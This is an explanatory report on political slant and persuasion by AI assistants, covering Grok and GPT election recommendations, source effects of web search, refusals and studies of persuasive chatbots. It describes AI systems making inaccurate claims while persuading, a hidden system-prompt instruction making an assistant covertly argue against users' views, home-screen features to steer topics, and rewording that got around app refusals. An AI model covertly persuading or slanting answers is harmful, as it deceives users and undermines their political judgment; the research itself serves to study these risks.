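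The models also used different sources. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% of its answers, the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%, and X in 41%. It tended to look up candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT looked up health care and abortion more often, and relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Some of the outlets GPT relied on have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), so commercial contracts might also affect political answers.

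The researchers then turned web search off. In a pilot of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose a Republican in one and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 and chose the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that GPT's choice is largely set by its weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources. A run without search on all 479 races is consistent with this conclusion, since Grok refused all three times in 441 of them and GPT in only 43. But in that run the researchers also supplied the candidates' names and parties, so it doesn't isolate the effect of turning search off.

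Parikh's conclusion about Grok may go slightly too far. Refusals hide whatever leaning a model has. Grok also writes its own search terms, so a leaning in its weights could be why it looks up crime and immigration. And the search tool may rank conservative pages highly regardless of the model's leaning. The study can't separate these possibilities. Each request to Grok also carried about 1,240 extra tokens, perhaps 900 words of English, that the researchers had not written and could neither read nor remove. This text may only explain how to use the search tool, but nobody outside the company can rule out political instructions.

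Web search can also push a model in a direction that nobody at the company wanted. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) built 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters before Japan's general election of February 2026. The profiles varied by gender and region, and nearly all included an opinion on one of twelve policies. The researchers asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, which party each voter should support. The voter's opinion changed the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while demographic details changed them by at most 7 points. For voters with left-wing opinions, all five models converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other left-wing parties held the same positions on the relevant issues.

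Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the pages that were available. The Communist Party lets anyone read its website and newspaper, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. The models also often treated the party's newspaper as independent journalism. Three competing companies got the same result, so a deliberate choice by any one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

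This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Grok cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source, yet its recommendations moved furthest towards the Communists when a voter opposed amending the constitution. Only one of the study's comparisons changed the sources for a single model during the campaign. When Miyazaki and Hall let Grok search X as well as the web, the share of its recommendations going to the governing Liberal Democrats fell by 1.4 points and the Communists' share fell by 1.0, while the share for Reiwa, a smaller party of the radical left, rose by 1.9. In this case, access to its owner's network shifted the assistant's recommendations only slightly, and to the left, away from Musk's own politics.

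The sources Grok uses also seem to depend on how people phrase the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five models a simple, open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the last 18 days of the midterm campaign. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources. Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet, which does not fit the idea that xAI simply feeds it conservative pages. Convovo instead required a single name, which may have led Grok to voter guides because they recommend a candidate.

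Outsiders can also influence these searches. Ben Torres Ezrick, a technology veteran, used AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, a site of candidate profiles written partly for chatbots to read. The *Washington Post* found that ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). Microsoft also owns a social network, but Copilot cited the Ballot Brief because Torres Ezrick had designed the site well.

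### The questions an assistant declines

A company can make an assistant decline a question by post-training the model, adding a line to the system prompt, or running a separate program that checks messages before the model answers. The ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined the question that Convovo had asked the models through the API. OpenAI replied that the API test did not represent ChatGPT users' experience and that it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default.

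The objection is partly right, because someone who opens either app and asks how to vote will not normally be given a party's candidate. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts election questions in the last four days before the midterms. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But Parikh reported that simple rewording got around the apps' refusals and produced recommendations much like those from the API. Developers also build other products on the API, and these may not have the same safeguards.

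An answer can be slanted even if it doesn't recommend a candidate. Participants in the ChatGPT test asked the same questions with the assistant's memory of their earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers moved about 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party, mainly through changes in emphasis. The shift is small and favors what the user already believes, rather than anything OpenAI is known to want.

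Refusals would be most useful to an owner if the assistant applied them unevenly. Suppose an assistant summarized scandals about one party's candidates but said it couldn't discuss allegations against the other's. Each refusal would look like caution, and someone would have to ask matched questions about both parties repeatedly to find the pattern.

Differences in how often two models refuse to answer can also make them look further apart than they are. When the Japanese voter profiles contained no political opinion, GPT-5 Mini declined 55% of requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 66%. The two versions of Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 41% and 50% of the time, compared with less than 5% for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini. Much of that gap came from GPT-5 Mini and Gemini often naming no party, so the recommendation rates alone overstate how much more conservative Grok was.

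### Why a slant does not prove intent

Counting a model's recommendations can't show whether anyone planned its political preference. In Convovo's test, Grok recommended Republicans, and Musk, whose company makes Grok, has spent more than $445 million supporting Republican candidates, according to Begeek. But GPT favored Democrats at least as strongly, and OpenAI has no owner with a comparable record of spending on Democrats. If GPT acquired such a lopsided preference without anyone planning it, Grok could have too. People at one or both companies may also have made choices that produced these results.

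The test also gave the models only the name of an electoral race. A human adviser would ask what the voter cares about. In Japan, where the researchers supplied that information, it mattered far more than anything else in the profile. Convovo therefore measured what the models do when forced to choose without a reason, which may not reliably predict how they treat users who explain what they want.

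There is also plenty of evidence that Musk does not fully control Grok. In June 2025 it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. In November 2025, after several changes to its prompt, Grok still recommended voting Democratic when a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) gave it sample ballots. Grok preferred Republicans in Convovo's test eleven months later, which might mean that xAI had gained more control. But the model was newer and the question different, and a single writer's test is weak evidence of how Grok usually behaved in 2025.

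A measured slant close to zero doesn't show that an owner isn't trying to steer its assistant. A firm might push hard against what a model has absorbed from the web and get only as far as answers near the center. A slant confined to the few policies that affect the firm's own business would also barely change an average over hundreds of political questions.

Better evidence of intent would come from a study like Martin and McCrain's of Sinclair, which followed the same stations before and after a change of owner. Researchers could ask an assistant the same questions every day and check whether the answers changed after the company edited the prompt or after its owner complained. Grok's published prompts make part of this possible, to the extent that they are complete. To study changes in post-training, outsiders would need the company's guidelines, its internal messages or an employee willing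 to talk. Regulators can sometimes demand such records, and the US Federal Trade Commission has a theory under which hidden steering could count as deceiving consumers.

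## How far a conversation with an AI changes people's views

Steering an assistant gives its owner political influence only if the answers change what people think. Researchers know most about overt persuasion, in which an assistant openly argues for a position at length. They have measured it repeatedly since 2024, nearly always with the same basic study design.

### The standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The average chat had seven exchanges and took nine minutes. A control group gave ratings without having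 a persuasive conversation. In later experiments, the control group usually chats with a model about something neutral.

Researchers measure the effect as the gap between the two groups' average final ratings, because people often give a slightly different rating the second time even without any persuasion. They usually report it in percentage points, but these are points on a rating scale, so an effect of 9 doesn't mean that 9 people in 100 changed sides. Because researchers paid the participants, the results measure the effect of having a conversation, not how many people would choose to have one.

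Chatting with an AI seems to persuade people more than reading a message does. In the UK experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one, but the UK experiments were large enough to detect differences that smaller studies can miss.

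### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models, their training and their instructions, which allowed them to compare several possible sources of persuasive power.

| Change | Points added to the effect |
|---|---|
| Later post-training of GPT-4o, at about the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
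| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, provide the clearest evidence that post-training affects persuasiveness. They differed by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

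The researchers trained a separate model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the reader's views. The chatbot wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reader saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, from about 6 points to 9. The small model then matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, in persuasiveness.

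The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that political scientists recommend to human campaigners, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

Personalization made little difference, which is surprising given how much attention targeted political advertising has received. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models what the user thought and why, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. No method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from tailoring. Neither experiment gave a model years of someone's posts and messages, which the owner of a social network has, so the finding may not apply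 to personalization with that data. But it suggests that an owner would gain more from changing the assistant's training or instructions than from studying its users.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

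The inaccuracy appears to be a side effect, because telling a Llama model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that a model asked for enough facts will "eventually" run out of good ones (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### Voters in three countries

Voters may be harder to persuade about a candidate than about a policy, because they have often made up their minds about the person. Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025). Before the 2024 American election, they had 2,306 citizens chat with a model promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

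The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the larger shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Even that shift changed few votes, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

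When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland before the 2025 national elections, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double figures in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The pattern fits the idea that persuasion works best where opinions are less settled, since almost all Americans had already formed a view of Trump by 2024.

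Here too, models became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. In all three countries, models promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stay factual.

### AI against expert persuaders

Persuading people better than a campaign advertisement is less impressive if a skilled person could do just as well as the AI in the same conversation. Until recently, the evidence suggested that people could. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies available by May 2025 and found a difference between AI and human persuaders of just 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero. But four of the seven used single messages instead of conversations, and several used models as old as GPT-3.

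*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations, each with either a person or one of several leading models, including Claude, GPT and Grok. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policies.

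| Human persuaders | Effect of a conversation, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies by vote, had three weeks' notice, and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The AI still led them by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Among people who began opposed to the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

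The researchers then invited the debaters to train against the AI that had beaten them. Over eight hours, 43 of them practiced with it, read its instructions, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what it would have written at any point. They came back writing longer messages with more facts. Their effect rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment, while the 4.6 uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

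The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers roughly matched its replies to theirs in length and speed. A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took 95 seconds, whereas the AI produced 294 words in under a second. With the AI limited to about 55 words and 92 seconds, the estimated difference between them was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

Some contest rules may have handicapped the humans. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and nobody could start typing a reply until the other person had finished. A real campaigner could paste in prepared paragraphs. Debaters and canvassers might also do better in speech, or with people who already know them. But social networks and assistants work mostly in text and at full speed, so the unconstrained result is the relevant one for a company that owns both.

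### Why the number of claims matters

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because it fits more checkable claims into a conversation. It made about 37 claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. The pattern held among the humans alone. Slowing the AI lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, about twice the drop in their sense of being understood.

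A longer list of arguments may be more persuasive because each extra claim adds a little weight, or because the list is more likely to include the one argument that a particular person cares about. People may also take the sheer number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters' figures imply that they made fewer than five claims per conversation, compared with the slowed AI's 12, yet the two tied. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept part of its lead. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or the debaters must have also persuaded people in some other way.

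In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused an instruction from the 2025 experiments that told models to use facts, and found that it didn't make them more persuasive overall. It helped Claude and Grok but made GPT much less persuasive. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Those that suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were associated with much larger shifts in views, but a model may propose an action only after the user has started to agree, so the suggestion may not have caused the shift.

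More worryingly, in the contest with experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with people changing their opinions. So readers' own judgment offers them little protection, and the accuracy of an assistant's arguments depends mainly on the company that trains and instructs it.

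In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. On a 100-point scale, the standard version raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, but most of the decrease remained. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

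An owner could write that instruction into the system prompt and remove it just as quickly. It also wouldn't prevent one-sidedness, because an assistant could follow it while listing only the true facts in favor of a tax cut.

### What people know about the persuader

Telling readers that an AI wrote a message does little to protect them from being persuaded. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports an experiment in which AI-written messages moved support for policies by nearly 10 points, and labeling them as AI-written did not significantly change that effect.

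Warning people about a motive works better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short notice that models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the shift in opinion by about half across two experiments with 3,208 Americans. One of the experiments used Grok 4.5. Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no detectable difference. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people also rated a model as less persuasive after warnings that it was biased.

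Users who believe that Grok reflects Musk's views will probably discount some of what it argues, much as Fox News's known politics kept many liberals away. An owner who wants to persuade users therefore has a reason to hide any steering of the model. But even if a warning halves the effect, some persuasion remains, and Lin and colleagues shifted the views of voters who knew exactly what the model was meant to do.

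### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades within months. In the UK experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In Lin and colleagues' study of American voters, about a third remained after a month.

The contest with experts had the longest follow-up. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero, leaving the AI 1.5 points ahead.

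The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and about three in ten of the original participants did not return. But people returned at similar rates whether they had talked with a human or an AI, so the comparison between the two is probably fair. Some effect lasted this long, which also makes it less likely that participants had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

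Because the effect fades, timing matters to an owner hoping to influence an election. A single conversation in January would have little effect left by November, while one in the final week could keep much of its effect until polling day. Repeated conversations might also sustain the effect, but nobody has tested this with open argument, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that hidden persuasion changed views little over that period.

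### Differences between models

The owner of a social network does not necessarily own the most persuasive model. Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. Participants discussed either a $15 minimum wage or whether illegal immigrants should qualify for reduced tuition at state colleges. The experiments measured the share of people who took the model's side afterwards, which is easier to relate to votes than ratings are.

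In the second experiment, run in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised that share by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise because the effects varied a lot between issues and sides. The ranking is more certain for the minimum wage alone, where Claude led Grok by 6 points. Claude also came first and Grok last overall in the earlier experiment, which used older versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok.

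Grok was the least persuasive of the AI models, but it still changed views more than a conventional campaign video. In the first experiment, Grok 4 raised support for the tuition policy by 18.8 points, while a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. The comparison slightly favors the AI, since a conversation takes much longer than a video. Even so, xAI would not have needed a better model to persuade people more than an advertisement would, provided that they were willing to talk with it.

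A model's instructions can also matter more than which company made it. GPT-5 moved 20.4% of people when told to persuade and 11.0% when told to rely on facts, a larger gap than the one between Claude and Grok. An owner might therefore make up for a weaker model by testing a few dozen prompts. The ranking is likely to become outdated quickly, because xAI has released several versions of Grok since the study. Chen and colleagues did not test Meta's models.

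All four models in the second experiment were more persuasive when they argued for the more liberal position. This may be due more to the participants than to the models, because each model argued against what the person already believed, so different people heard the liberal and conservative arguments.

### From opinions to actions

A changed rating matters politically only if it leads someone to vote, donate or campaign, and it does not seem to do so automatically. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models urged UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

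Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the AI's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05. In the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight approaches tested. A mixture of techniques, including helping people plan when and how to act, raised signing by 23.7 points.

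Part of the explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Political campaigns likewise distinguish persuading opponents from mobilizing supporters. An assistant could affect an election by getting one party's sympathizers to vote, without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would not detect this effect.

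The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 15 combinations to compare, the data are compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5. The eight techniques also produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, so there was little variation in signatures for opinions to predict.

In their last contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations to Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. When participants got a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Giving away a £1 bonus is also a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

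### Who gains from persuasive AI

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. First, corporations, governments and well-funded campaigns could buy the best systems and use them in place of the professional persuaders they now employ. Second, even if every campaign could use the same models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models will produce arguments for. A firm might let its assistant write a case for lower taxes but not one for breaking up technology companies.

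The second route fits an integrated owner, and it depends on how easily people can use a different model rather than on having the most persuasive one. With some extra training, a small Llama model became as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o, so a determined campaign could probably build its own persuasive model if a large company refused to help. An ordinary user who asks Grok or Meta AI about a policy is less likely to look for a second model, or to know that the first one left something out.

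Persuasive AI could also spread influence more widely by giving small charities and local activists skilled advocacy they could never have afforded, which would help them compete with richer opponents. If the AI persuades by supplying information, people might also end up better informed. That depends on what the conversation replaces, since ordinary political advertising is often selective or misleading too, and on how accurate the model is. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

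## Why ordinary use of an assistant persuades much less

Nearly all experiments on persuasive AI pay people to discuss a political subject with a model. Ordinary users open an assistant to plan a trip or fix a spreadsheet, so its owner has to wait for them to bring up politics or have the assistant raise it uninvited, as Grok did with South Africa in 2025. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla measured how much difference this makes. They built a working assistant, gave it to 3,160 American voters, and had it covertly argue against some of those voters' views for eight weeks.

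### An experiment with a working assistant

Velez and colleagues emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant they gave participants could search the web, read files, write code and hold a spoken conversation. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. The researchers asked people who already used another assistant to import a summary of their preferences, so that the new one would feel familiar. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to try it on tasks such as planning a trip, and average trust in it rose slightly.

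The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Opinions on UBI should be fairly easy to move, because few Americans have firm views on it and politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas. It also comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. An AI company might want to promote it, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a nonprofit that studies such payments as a response to job losses from AI.

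In early August 2026 the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. For 1,422 people, they added a hidden instruction to the system prompt that told the assistant to argue against the user's view of UBI. When a conversation already touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, the assistant was to "weave in one or two sentences making the case". It could do this at most once per conversation and had to drop the subject if there was no natural opening. A control group of 1,106 used the same assistant without the instruction. The other 632 also used the unmodified assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

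During the eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about UBI.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes, in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 pp | 21 pp |

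The one-point change in support has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it could easily be chance. The evidence for the 0.034 SD effect is only slightly stronger. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had registered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the intended direction, but the effect's 95% interval starts just below zero. Even the upper end of that interval, 0.069 SD, is only about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect grew over time.

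The comparison slightly favors overt persuasion, because those participants answered the questions minutes after their conversation, while a covert argument might have reached someone weeks before the survey. If the overt effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the UK experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 SD after a month, still four times the covert effect. A second survey four weeks later would have tested this, but the researchers cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

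### How rarely the subject came up

People in the covert group each had about 65 conversations with the assistant. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Some mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the assistant clearly argued its assigned side.

The researchers had expected the assistant to reach nearly everyone. In tests of the final instruction on real opening messages from the first four weeks, the assistant had mentioned UBI in 30% of conversations when it favored the policy and 23% when it opposed the policy. Those messages may have been unusually easy to connect to UBI, since some of the paid tasks in those weeks involved looking up economic data.

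By the researchers' later count, the assistant also raised UBI in only 11% of the conversations in which something the person wrote could have led to it. Each person had about 18 such conversations. An owner could therefore get more mentions with a bolder instruction, but users would be more likely to notice.

Most political subjects would offer fewer openings than UBI did. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. An assistant would have a natural opening to argue about abortion in about one of every 2,500 conversations on average, or around once every six years for one person at the participants' rate of use.

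### A news digest and suggested questions

Five weeks into the experiment, the assistant had mentioned UBI to only about a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then changed the home screen. On September 9, they added an economics story to the top of each user's daily digest of news and events. A week later, they added conversation starters, which invited users to discuss one of several economic or financial topics with the assistant. All three groups got both features, and users could ignore them.

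The share of the covert group that had encountered UBI then rose from about a third to 60% in the last three weeks. In the two weeks before the changes, the assistant reached about 32 new people a week. The researchers calculate that at that pace it would have needed 11 more weeks to reach the same share.

Everyone got the new features at about the same time, so this is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized one. A change in the news or in what people used the assistant for could have contributed to the rise, though it would have had to be large and happen in the right week. The researchers also can't tell how much of the rise came from the digest and how much from the starters.

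The changes affected what people talked about without making the assistant pushier. Its instruction stayed the same, and neither feature argued for or against UBI. This makes the method hard for users to recognize, because a news story about layoffs looks like any other news story. Many commercial assistants already suggest questions on their home screens, and a firm that also runs a social network has far more places to put stories that might prompt users to ask about a topic.

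### Why brief mentions had little effect

The low exposure explains only part of the gap between covert and overt persuasion. To estimate the effect on people who actually received an argument, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received one. Among those who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised that share by 51 percentage points:

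0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

This estimate assumes the instruction affected people's views only through those arguments. By this estimate, if the assistant had got its argument to everyone, its effect would have been roughly twice what it was in the experiment, but still only a fifth of the effect of an overt conversation. So the assistant persuaded less than an overt conversation more because its argument was weak than because some people never saw it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.136 SD, but even the top of that range is well under half of the overt effect.

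The messages were weak partly because they were short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. If an AI persuades mainly by supplying many claims, a sentence or two in an answer about household budgets has room for few of them. When the assistant opposed UBI, it also tended to describe the policy's supposed benefits before expressing doubts. This may be why the covert effect was only 0.022 SD among people who had supported UBI, compared with 0.057 among those who had opposed it. The overt conversation instead moved supporters more.

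Receiving more arguments did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings they would give the assistant to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the effect of the hidden instruction was no larger in the first group. But the groups differed by only about one conversation over eight weeks, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an assistant returned to a subject every day.

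A pilot from the first weeks suggests that covert persuasion can work much better when the conversation is already about the subject. For nine days in July, the researchers randomly gave each of the 4,423 enrolled participants one of two versions of the assistant. One would argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and search for favorable evidence, and the other would give a balanced account. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one. The difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later and was undetectable by about nine weeks.

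Velez and colleagues regard the pilot as similar to an overt conversation because participants had been told what to talk about. But the assistant never revealed its aim, and people also raise political subjects in ordinary use, as when someone asks Grok what a border bill would do. The paper's conclusion that a company needs overt persuasion to have a meaningful effect is therefore a little too strong. The pilot had a different subject and the researchers did not preregister it, so its effect can't be compared directly with the UBI results. Still, it suggests that an assistant's owner would gain more from slanting answers to political questions than from slipping politics into other answers.

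### What users noticed

Even this restrained instruction made people think less of the assistant. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated it 0.13 SD higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 SD higher for bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. These shifts are small, at about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, but they are three to four times as large as the shift in opinions about UBI.

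The evidence of a backlash is weak in some respects. The researchers added these questions to their plan late in the study, and the results are only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. People in the covert group said they trusted the assistant as much as everyone else did, and they sent it about as many messages. Since the researchers were paying them to use it, the experiment doesn't show whether real customers would have left. The consent form also mentioned possible exposure to persuasive information, which may have made people more watchful than usual.

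Open advocacy was far more obvious. People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than a control chatbot that had talked about autumn. To estimate how users might react to open advocacy in ordinary use, Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages to which the covert assistant had replied by mentioning UBI, and generated an alternative reply to each under the overt instruction. A separate model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher on average. Its predictions are only a rough substitute for users' reactions, but they suggest that an owner who makes an assistant argue harder probably also makes it less pleasant to use.

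Suspicion also makes the arguments themselves less effective. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The model tried to change their minds in three short exchanges. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed against their party. Others read the same warning along with facts about Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump if they were Democrats or Nancy Pelosi if they were Republicans.

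Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter warning and 0.86 after the longer one, so the longer warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans responded about equally. People who had read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, so they were resisting the model rather than ignoring it. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again.

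DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning that AI systems may be biased, which described bias as a flaw that developers try to correct, made no detectable difference. Orchinik and Rand's notice did work without naming a party, but it warned of deliberate persuasion. People may discount a source when they suspect a motive or an opponent, but not when they hear only that it makes mistakes. If so, an owner with well-known politics loses influence mainly over users on the other side.

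### How often people discuss politics with assistants

Covert persuasion works best when users raise politics themselves, so it matters how often they do. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and does not own a social network. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for advice on whom or what to vote for. A much broader category that includes public policy and social issues made up 5.75%.

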